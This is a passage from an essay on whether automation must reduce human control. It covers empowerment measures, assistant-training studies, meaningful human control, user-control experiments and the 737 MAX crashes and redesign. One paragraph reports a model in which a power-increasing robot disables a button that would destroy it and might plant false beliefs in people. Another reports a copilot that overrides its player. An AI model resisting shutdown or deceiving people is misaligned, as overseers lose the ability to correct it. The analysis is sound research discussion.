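The same risk limits what we can conclude from time frames. Long-term control is worth having only if the machine does its short-term work properly, because a person who can change the settings once an hour cannot prevent damage that happens in three seconds.

### A measure of control in bits

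The reply would be more convincing with a way to measure how much a person can bring about. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed such a measure for animals and robots in *Empowerment*. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can transmit to its later perceptions. It is high when different actions lead to clearly different results, because the agent can then tell from the result which action it took, and zero when every action leads to the same result.

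As a formula:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*A* is the sequence of actions and *S* is the later state of the world, as far as the agent can perceive it. *H*(*S*) is how uncertain the later state is to someone who doesn't know which actions the agent took, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. The difference, *I*(*A*; *S*), is called mutual information. It depends on how often the agent takes each sequence of actions, so "max" means the largest value that any set of frequencies could produce. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

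The calculation is simple when each action always has the same result. Knowing the action then removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero. *H*(*S*) is greatest when all *n* possible outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ *n*. Two equally likely outcomes give 1 bit, four give 2 and sixteen give 4.

The table compares three ways of heating a bedroom overnight. All the numbers are invented.

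| Heating | Decisions by resident | Decisions by machine | Resident's share | Morning temperatures the resident can choose from | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-fed stove | 5 | 0 | 100% | 2 (warm or cold) | 1 bit |
| Thermostat | 1 | 40 | 2.4% | 16 | 4 bits |
| "Smart" thermostat that ignores its dial | 0 | 41 | 0% | 1 | 0 bits |

With each row, automation rises and the resident's share of the decisions falls, as the sceptic expects. But empowerment rises from 1 bit to 4 bits when the thermostat takes over the adjustments, then falls to zero when the smart thermostat also takes over the choice of temperature. If control means reach over outcomes, more automation can therefore increase or reduce it, depending on what the designer automates.

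Invented numbers can show only that this pattern is possible, and they depend on what one decides to measure. A resident who stayed up all night feeding the stove could reach more than two temperatures, which would raise the stove's score. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent can perceive, so the thermostat's score is lower if the resident can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Unreliable controls also reduce the score. A two-way switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

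*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence someone could have, from effective empowerment, the influence their actual pattern of behaviour has. A resident who always leaves the dial at 20 degrees has 4 bits of potential empowerment and no effective empowerment. Potential empowerment suits the dispute better, since residents who are satisfied with the heating and leave it alone still control it. But it counts every option as one that people could use, and Bainbridge's operators, whose skills had faded from lack of practice, might not be able to use them all.

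### Assistants trained on the measure

A designer who accepts empowerment as a measure of control can train a machine to increase it. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) did this for machines that help people without knowing their goals. They first tested the idea in a simulation where blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant tried to infer the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, the person always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, the person succeeded only 55 per cent of the time. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the goal and the person waited beside it forever. With an assistant that increased the person's empowerment instead, the person reached the goal every time but took 4.8 steps.

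Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but couldn't see the flags. With an ordinary copilot, players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time. This rose to 33 per cent when the team also rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the lander's position varied in ten random simulations.

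Participants' comments suggested that the second copilot kept the lander steadier but left them with less control over the left and right thrusters. The sceptic can point to the lost thruster commands and the critics to the extra landings, which matter more to someone who wants to land. But when the team gave the substitute measure too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which keeps the craft stable and many positions within reach but prevents the player from landing.

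Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. They reasoned that programmers have little influence while typing predictable code. So they trained a language model to write that code and stop when the next words became uncertain, which often means the programmer has a choice to make. To find these points, they used a language model to estimate the probability of each possible continuation.

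In a double-blind study, 14 of 18 programmers said they preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). The programmers accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.18 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. In a separate test, a second language model stood in for the programmer. Its rate of solving problems was on average 192 per cent higher with this assistant than with one trained by ordinary imitation.

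A defender of the trade-off could reasonably cite the study with human programmers as support, because the preferred assistant did less of the writing and left more to the programmer. It made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333, and they were about half as long. The team measured preferences and editing but didn't directly measure how much control people had. All the tasks were programming-contest problems, where the goal is clear from the start. The study suggests that it matters where an assistant stops, but it is weak evidence that people can keep more control while the machine does more.

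### Options, understanding and other people

Klyubin and colleagues noticed from the start that empowerment does not depend on whether an option is useful. They imagined a creature living in complete darkness that can produce a flash of light and see it. This ability adds to the creature's empowerment even if the flash serves no purpose.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, constructed a case where maximising empowerment leads to bad help. A person has four possible goals and three turns. One assistant lets them reach any of the goals, while another blocks all four and gives them a board of seven useless switches. On each turn they can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so they have eight choices per turn and 512 possible sequences. The board gives 9 bits of empowerment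 and the real help gives about 3.7, so an assistant trained only to maximise empowerment would choose the board.

They designed that case to make the measure fail. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, they ranked 50 situations by empowerment and by a score based on how likely the person was to achieve their goals. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.58, so the two tended to agree but often differed.

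Information also doesn't guarantee that people get what they ask for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. If a thermostat's dial is wired backwards, an observer who knows this can infer the resident's wishes perfectly, since a cold room means the resident wanted a warm one. The measure therefore gives the backwards dial the same score as a correct one, even though a resident who doesn't know about the wiring gets the wrong temperature every time.

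Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore prefer to count the goals that a person can achieve, allowing for human error. They estimate the probability *C* that a person who tried for each goal would achieve it, raise each probability to a power greater than one so that reliable success counts for more, add up the results and take the logarithm. With their suggested power of 2, the score is log₂ of the sum of *C*². Someone who can be sure of achieving any of 16 goals gets 4 bits, the same as before.

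The scores differ when people make mistakes. Suppose a person using a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With 19 options they get the right one about 53 per cent of the time, and with 100 options about 17 per cent. As the menu grows, Heitzig and Potham's score falls from 2.4 bits to 1.5, but empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6 because it is calculated for the best possible use of the controls. Fading skills would also lower Heitzig and Potham's score, even if the machine's controls stayed the same, so a defender of the trade-off could use that score to express Bainbridge's argument.

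Their measure has awkward consequences of its own. In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham show that a robot trying to increase someone's power would usually let the person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because once destroyed, it could never help again. They also expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. They leave open whether these effects are undesirable. If a machine disabled the button that destroys it, most people would probably say they had lost some control over it, whatever it scored on this measure.

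Giving one person more control can also leave another with less. Two residents who share a thermostat can't both choose the temperature. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated assistants that moved boxes for a user on a small grid while a bystander pursued goals nearby. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In some layouts the assistant stood on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

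Inferring the user's goal was a worse aim for the assistant than empowerment. When Yang and colleagues trained it to infer the goal and allowed it to freeze the bystander, the bystander lost influence in 96 per cent of the layouts. They also trained the assistant to increase the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this new aim increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

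These simulations use a grid of 25 squares, so the percentages are weak evidence about offices or hospitals. But the simulations show that automation can increase one person's control while reducing another's. Anyone who claims that a system has "high human control" should therefore specify whose control they mean.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have developed an account of control that doesn't depend on counting options. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks about autonomous weapons. An officer who can send such a weapon against any of a hundred targets has many options, but critics of these weapons ask whether anyone would be responsible for the deaths.

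In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, which *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does and what effects it may have.

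They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons.

A system can have tracking without empowerment, or the reverse. A smart thermostat might not respond to its dial but keep a room warm because it detects a baby there. The dial gives the resident 0 bits of empowerment, yet the heating responds to a reason the resident cares about. The board of useless switches gives a person 9 bits but responds to none of their reasons.

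Researchers have applied tracking to reasons at several scales. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, lists moral reasons such as obeying regulations, strategic ones such as going home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. The last three resemble Shneiderman's time frames. A system can track reasons well at one scale and badly at another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that software may respond perfectly to someone's immediate intentions but fail to serve their longer-term ones. For example, an assistant might book every meeting its user asks for and fill a week the user had hoped to spend writing.

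Philosophers also disagree about whether a system has to track good reasons or just the reasons its user acts on. A breath-test interlock reduces a drunk driver's empowerment, but if only good reasons count, it may bring the car under more meaningful human control, because the driver has a strong reason not to drive. This use of the word "control" is defensible, but very different from what most users mean when they ask for it.

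Tracing also requires that someone properly understand and endorse the system, which counting outcomes does not measure. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as saying that systems without such a person are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". So a thermostat that always chose the right temperature would still fail if nobody understood how it worked. But one engineer at the manufacturer could satisfy the condition, even if the resident didn't understand the thermostat and couldn't change anything about it. Tracing can therefore ensure that someone is answerable for a machine without giving its users any power over it.

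Neither condition limits how much a machine may do, so meaningful human control doesn't imply the trade-off assumption. It would be hard to plot against automation, though. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for degrees of control or treats it as all or nothing. Researchers have started trying to measure it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with data on how people drive partly automated cars, including in a setup where the driver takes over completely by turning the steering wheel.

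Liu and Xu report that the term still has no agreed definition. They want people to be able to understand and correct an AI system, which is more than tracking and tracing strictly require. They recommend dividing authority according to risk. AI could decide routine matters such as data entry alone, make proposals under human supervision where the risk is moderate, and act only as a support tool in surgery or the use of weapons. This brings back a short scale of levels, with the person making the final decision where mistakes would be worst. People often have the least time for these decisions, and a surgeon or an officer who can't check the machine's advice before acting on it has final authority but little control over the outcome.

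## What experiments show when users are given control over automation

Shneiderman says that successful systems let people choose how much automated help they want, such as whether to use automated parking. Researchers can test this idea by giving people more control over a machine without making the machine do less. Many have run roughly this kind of experiment, but they measure different things. Some ask people how much control they feel they have, some record how far people change what the machine does, and others look only at how good the result is.

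One of these outcomes can improve without the others. A resident can feel in control of a thermostat whose dial does nothing, or use a working thermostat to set a temperature that keeps them awake.

### How much control people want

People seem to value being able to correct a machine even when it takes them longer. Roy, Zhang and Vogel (2019), in *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, gave 750 online participants a game-like task that software could do for them. They varied the software's accuracy and its controllability, meaning how easily and how far a person could change its result by hand. When controllability was high, participants remained just as satisfied even if the software was very inaccurate. Overall, they strongly preferred working by hand, even though this was much slower than using the automation, and even when the manual controls were very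 poor.

Shneiderman could welcome the satisfaction result, since good controls made up for bad automation. The preference for slow manual work suggests that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a system helps people get things done. However, that preference may not apply to tasks like tax returns, which people may enjoy less than a game.

Sometimes people won't use a machine unless they have some control over it. In the first experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), 288 people predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that a statistical model could make the predictions, but that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, only 32 per cent chose the model. Among those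 who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. The group that could make adjustments also produced more accurate forecasts and earned bigger bonuses.

Dietvorst and his colleagues then reduced the amount of control in an online experiment with 816 people. Of the people offered a model they couldn't change, 47 per cent chose it. Among those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the figures were 71, 71 and 68 per cent. Someone who can move a forecast by up to 10 whole percentiles in either direction has 21 forecasts to choose from, and someone limited to 2 has five. Empowerment therefore falls from about 4.4 bits to 2.3, but this made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. A company that wants customers to accept its software may therefore need to offer them only a token amount of control.

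In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers assigned a method for the first ten forecasts instead of offering a choice. People who had to accept the model's forecasts were less satisfied than those who could change them, but significantly more accurate than those who could change them freely. People who could change the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with complete freedom. So the adjustments didn't improve the forecasts. In the earlier experiments, control raised accuracy because it led more people to use the model, which forecast better than they did. It also made some people more willing to give up control. When everyone chose a method for the next ten forecasts, 30 per cent of those who had been able to make changes chose to leave the forecasts entirely to the model, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not.

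People can also be wrong about how much control they have. Cimolino and colleagues (2023) studied people playing games in which software handled some of the controls. Some players thought they could control actions they could not, while others stopped believing they could control the games at all.

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing and controlling what happens. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, many studies have found that automation weakens it. *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art* found that people's sense of agency and ownership varied with how they made pictures with AI, and suggests that removing meaningful choices may reduce both agency and creative flow. Defenders of the trade-off can fairly cite this research as evidence about felt control. It is weaker evidence about actual influence,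 because a user who wrongly believes that the controls don't work could still use them.

### Steering an image search

Pathologists have tested controls with a more practical purpose in SMILY, an experimental tool that searches a database for images similar to the tissue sample they are examining. A neural network turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, and the tool returns the images whose numbers are closest to the sample's. But the network can't identify which similarities matter for the diagnosis, so it may match images on a large, irrelevant feature and miss a small, important one.

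Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, gave pathologists three ways to redirect the search without changing the network or making it do less. They could crop the image to a single gland, pick out good examples from the results, or move a slider to ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as fused glands. To make a slider, the team had pathologists label images with and without the feature, then found the direction on the map that separated the two groups. Moving the slider shifts the search along that direction.

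The team first checked whether the controls worked. Pathologists compared results from before and after a change, without knowing which were which, and rated how strongly the desired feature appeared. The feature was stronger after the change in 88 per cent of comparisons for cropping, 82 per cent for examples and 99 per cent for sliders.

Twelve other pathologists then examined six difficult prostate images each, three with these tools and three with an ordinary list of similar images. On seven-point scales, they rated the images they found with the tools as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7) and reported less effort (2.8 against 3.3). Eleven of the 12 strongly preferred the version with the tools. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with the tools (*p* = .55), although a study this small could easily miss a modest difference.

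This is good evidence for Shneiderman's view. The pathologists gained influence over a machine that did as much as before, and the extra controls reduced their effort. But they were specialists with years of experience, and the machine only found images for them. They made the diagnoses themselves, so they never had to decide whether to overrule the machine.

Heer (2019), in *Agency plus Automation*, describes similar tools for cleaning data, exploring it and translating text. The software offers help in a form that both the software and the user can work with, which Heer calls a shared representation. For example, a data-cleaning program might propose a rule for splitting a column of addresses into streets and towns, and the analyst could read, edit or reject the rule. Heer presents his systems as case studies, so they are better evidence that designers can build such tools than of how much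 the added control improves the work.

### When overruling the machine makes things worse

Overruling a machine's answer is riskier than redirecting its search. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task with 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. Participants chose between almost identical forecasts from the model and from another person. One group had to submit the chosen forecast unchanged, and the other could change it first. Being able to change the forecast raised how often people chose the model from 66 to 73 per cent, and their confidence in their forecasts from 41 to 48 out of 100. But the average error also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (*p* = .04).

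The loss of accuracy was small, but people did not focus their corrections on the worst forecasts. They changed 60 per cent of the forecasts that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64 per cent of the better ones, and they made smaller changes to the bad forecasts than to the better ones. They probably couldn't recognise the worst errors because they had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so a profile that misled the model was likely to mislead them too.

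A machine's mistakes can also affect people's own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from what they believed was an AI system. Their judgements were worse when the support was incorrect.

Some arithmetic shows why overruling is so hard to do well. Suppose a machine chooses between two answers and is right in a proportion *a* of cases. A person overrules it in a proportion *f* of the cases where it is right and a proportion *h* of the cases where it is wrong. Together they are right in this proportion of cases:

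*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

This is higher than *a* only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. This threshold rises to 19 times for a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, and to 99 times for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. The person must be more selective when the machine is more accurate, which is one reason Bainbridge's "impossible task" gets harder as computers improve.

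*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

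The same pattern appeared across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems.

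Most of those systems were older than the current generation of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked small samples themselves. The overall results are similar:

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
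| Whichever was better, people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone, but only 171 comparisons included the AI working by itself. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This fits the critics' advice to design the whole working arrangement, although experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

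These analyses undermine the common belief that giving a person the final say makes any system better. They measure performance, usually against the experimenters' idea of a good result, so they don't show that automation reduces human control. Whether a hotel review is fake doesn't depend on what the person wants, but someone commissioning a picture decides what a good picture is, and the AI has to learn what they want. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations did significantly better when the task was to make something (*g* = 0.19) than when it was to choose between set answers (*g* = −0.27), though the gain on making things was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

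### Editing an agent's plan

AI agents give people a plan to edit as well as an answer to accept or reject. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan. Some could check each action before the agent took it, then approve it, comment on it or specify a different one. Others could do both or neither. The table gives the share of tasks that each group completed correctly:

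| | Agent acts by itself | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's plan stands** | 54% | 53% |
| **User can edit the plan** | 47% | 56% |

Neither kind of control made a significant difference overall, but there were differences on individual tasks. In the currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, while 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it succeeded. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it cut the success rate from about 92 per cent to 79 per cent. When the task was to plan a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, checking the agent's actions raised the success rate from 6 per cent to 23 per cent.

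So the controls helped when there was a mistake to fix and sometimes did harm when there wasn't. Even when there was a mistake, most people failed to fix it. Participants with more control also reported a heavier workload and less confidence, and were no better at judging when to trust the agent.

Shneiderman could reply that these were mediocre controls. Some participants asked for an undo command and a way to reorder steps by dragging, which his rules about quick, reversible actions would have led a designer to include. The agent was also weak by the standards of late 2026, since it got about a third of the tasks wrong even with a perfect plan. A more reliable agent would leave people fewer mistakes to fix, so careless edits would do net harm more often. But people also give such agents longer, vaguer tasks, where users have more to say about what they want.

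Checking every action adds control, but it also makes the agent less automated on the ten-level scale, because the agent has to wait for approval. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that programming agents should instead handle low-level steps alone and stop at decisions that shape the rest of the work. A programmer could then redirect the agent partway through, rather than accept or reject a finished job. The closest tested design is probably the coding assistant by Ellis and colleagues that stopped writing when the next words became uncertain.

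### Deliberate friction

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, worry that people mistake a fluent AI answer for a correct one and stop thinking. They propose making answers harder to accept by showing users several AI systems that disagree, including one that plays devil's advocate, so that users have to weigh the arguments themselves.

They also reject the zero-sum view of automation. Instead, they chart how much a person depends on AI against how much mental effort the interface demands, and they want both to be high. The chart looks like Shneiderman's, but it measures mental effort where his measures human control. A loan applicant could think hard about three conflicting AI assessments and still have no way to change the bank's decision.

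Xu, Shen and their colleagues offer a theory and a research plan that includes tracking people's eye movements, pupils and brain activity, but they report no results from users. In the agent experiment, participants who were more involved worked harder without consistently doing better, which gives some reason for caution. Friction might still help if it directs people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Asking for more effort on every answer would also encourage people to overrule the right ones.

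### The missing comparison

Control improved results mainly when people could contribute something the machine lacked. The bird-spotters were better than the AI at the task, and people planning the trip to Japan could see when an itinerary didn't match the request. The pathologists knew which feature they were looking for, although control improved their search results and not, measurably, their diagnoses. In the forecasting experiments, however, people had the same facts as the model and used them less well. Letting them make limited adjustments was still useful because it made them more willing to use the model, and they couldn't make its forecasts much worse.

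None of these experiments fully tests the trade-off, because none varies how much the machine does separately from how well people can control it. Roy and his colleagues varied the software's accuracy, which is different from how much of the task it does. The experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis varied the degree of automation but not the quality of the controls. In Blocks World, the most autonomous agent was also the one people could direct least.

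A better experiment would have four groups. Two would use a machine that does a little of the job, and two would use one that does most of it. Within each pair, one group would have basic controls and the other would be able to preview, pause, redirect and undo what the machine does. Once participants were used to the system, it would fail without warning. The researchers would separately measure participants' sense of control, their influence and the quality of the result, before and after the failure.

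If the strict trade-off is true, people with the more automated machine should have less influence even when their controls are excellent. Shneiderman would expect good controls to prevent that loss. Someone with the more moderate view that automation usually reduces human control might agree with him about the period before the failure, but would expect people with the more automated machine to recover badly afterwards, whatever controls they had.

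The experiment would also have to last long enough for skills to fade, which may take months or years. The pathologists spent about an hour and a half examining images, and most people in the agent experiment finished in about half an hour.

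## What accidents and driverless cars show

Experimenters can't put trained people in real danger, so accident reports are the main evidence on how automation fails in use. Shneiderman cites two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Patriot missiles that hit friendly aircraft in 2003, and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 as examples of excessive automation. But the amount of automation may have been reasonable, and the fault may have been that people couldn't see what the machines were doing or had no good way to stop them. If so, designers could fix the fault without automating less, as critics of the trade-off would expect.

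### The silent autopilot

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, thought that most such accidents were of this kind. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990, he blamed poor feedback for accidents that others attributed to "overautomation".

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the aircraft from turning right by correcting more and more strongly, until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

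Another crew was luckier when their aircraft was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by gradually turning the control wheel. The flight engineer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge, and the captain sent him to look at the wing. The captain then saw that the wheel was turned to one side and had the first officer switch off the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll, which confirmed that it was out of balance.

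Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the flying to the first officer instead. The captain would still not have been flying the plane. But a first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier.

Norman also describes a case that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer made the usual calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered them. Norman concludes that the danger is a lack of feedback, whether from a machine or a person.

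The Cape Cod crash shows that people can lose track of a flight without automation, but not that automation is rarely to blame. Norman himself explains why automation would often leave people uninformed. An autopilot can work well without informing anyone, so an engineer can finish building one without thinking about feedback. His argument therefore works well against the claim that automation necessarily leaves people uninformed, but poorly against the claim that it usually does.

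Good feedback is also hard to design. In both the 747 and the leaking aircraft, the control wheel was visibly turning. When Norman joined an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the accident report. More alarms wouldn't have helped much, since crews already had too many unreliable ones. Norman wanted automation that commented on events as a colleague would, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it for faults in general. He thought designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, because the automation of his day was at the worst point in between. It could take over from people but couldn't handle every emergency or keep them informed.

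### Two crashes of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the new engines tended to push the nose up and made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle became too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

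MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could stop or reverse its stabilizer commands with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. To disable it, they had to use two cutout switches, which also disconnected their electric trim, so they then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

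On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one because of a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in one six-minute period, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The crew countered each command, though the last few only partly, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

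Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They noticed the stabilizer moving by itself, used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand all the way to their destination. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), took this as a sign that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the failure could deal with it. But the captain had discussed the aircraft's recent problems with an engineer before take-off, which helped him identify the fault. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered 737 MAX crews to use the cutout switches in such an emergency and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

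On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the switches and apparently used them. By then the stabilizer was well out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which suggests someone had switched the trim back on. MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died. The two crashes killed 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

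Much of this fits Norman's argument. Indonesian investigators, quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, said that the flight manual and crew training did not cover MCAS. Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light, according to the House committee's staff. Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to display a message when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. The crews did get alerts, but a single bad sensor set off several at once, and none indicated which problem to deal with first.

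However, missing information doesn't fully explain the accidents, since the Ethiopian crew knew about the cutout switches and still couldn't recover. MCAS could repeat its command until the stabilizer had moved so far that pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone. At the end of Lion Air 610, the force needed on the column exceeded 100 pounds, while the regulatory limit was 75.

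Shneiderman says that the designers believed MCAS could not fail and therefore left it out of the manual. According to the NTSB, however, Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly, but assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it at once. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but without the shaking column and conflicting readings that a bad sensor would also cause. On this basis it rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and a system with that rating did not need a second sensor. So Boeing relied heavily on human control. It justified weaker automation by assuming that pilots could step in, but did not give them the knowledge they needed to do so.

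### What the redesign changed

The FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground until November 2020, when it approved a new version of the software. MCAS stayed, because without it or something comparable the aircraft would not meet the rules on handling. The main changes were these:

| | Original MCAS | Approved redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Acts on one | Compares both, and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
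| Repetition | Can start again five seconds after the pilot stops trimming | Acts once, and cannot start again until the angle of attack has fallen |
| Limit | Each command adds to the last | Stops while pilots can still control the nose with the column |
| Information | Sensor disagreement message only with an optional gauge | Message on every aircraft, eight new or revised procedures, and extra training |

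Boeing also had the two flight control computers check each other, so they can detect and stop a wrong stabilizer command. When MCAS returns the stabilizer to its earlier position after a manoeuvre, it now accounts for any trimming the pilot has done in the meantime.

This is close to a real-world test of the critics' claim. MCAS still activates without pilot input, and the software as a whole does more than before because it now compares sensors and monitors its own commands. Yet the pilots have more control. They can fly the aircraft with the column even if MCAS activates wrongly, and using the trim switches no longer causes it to activate again. Automation and human control both increased in the same aircraft, which is evidence against the assumption that more of one must mean less of the other.

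A defender of the trade-off can reasonably answer that the pilots gained control largely because Boeing took power away from MCAS, by capping how far and how often it could move the stabilizer. In Bradshaw's terms, the redesign made the software more self-sufficient and less self-directed. Still, the pilots gained control without the machine having to do less work, which is impossible under the strict version of the trade-off assumption.

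The redesign also gives some support to people who doubt that operators can take over in time. The FAA required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. So Boeing had to give pilots better controls and also make the automation safer when pilots are slow or confused. The second change would have been worthwhile even without a better manual.

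No one can say which change mattered most, because Boeing made them together. The FAA based its approval on safety analyses, simulator sessions and test flights, including more than 4,000 hours of testing by the company. These were suitable ways to judge the aircraft's safety, but they did not measure how much each change added to pilots' control.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

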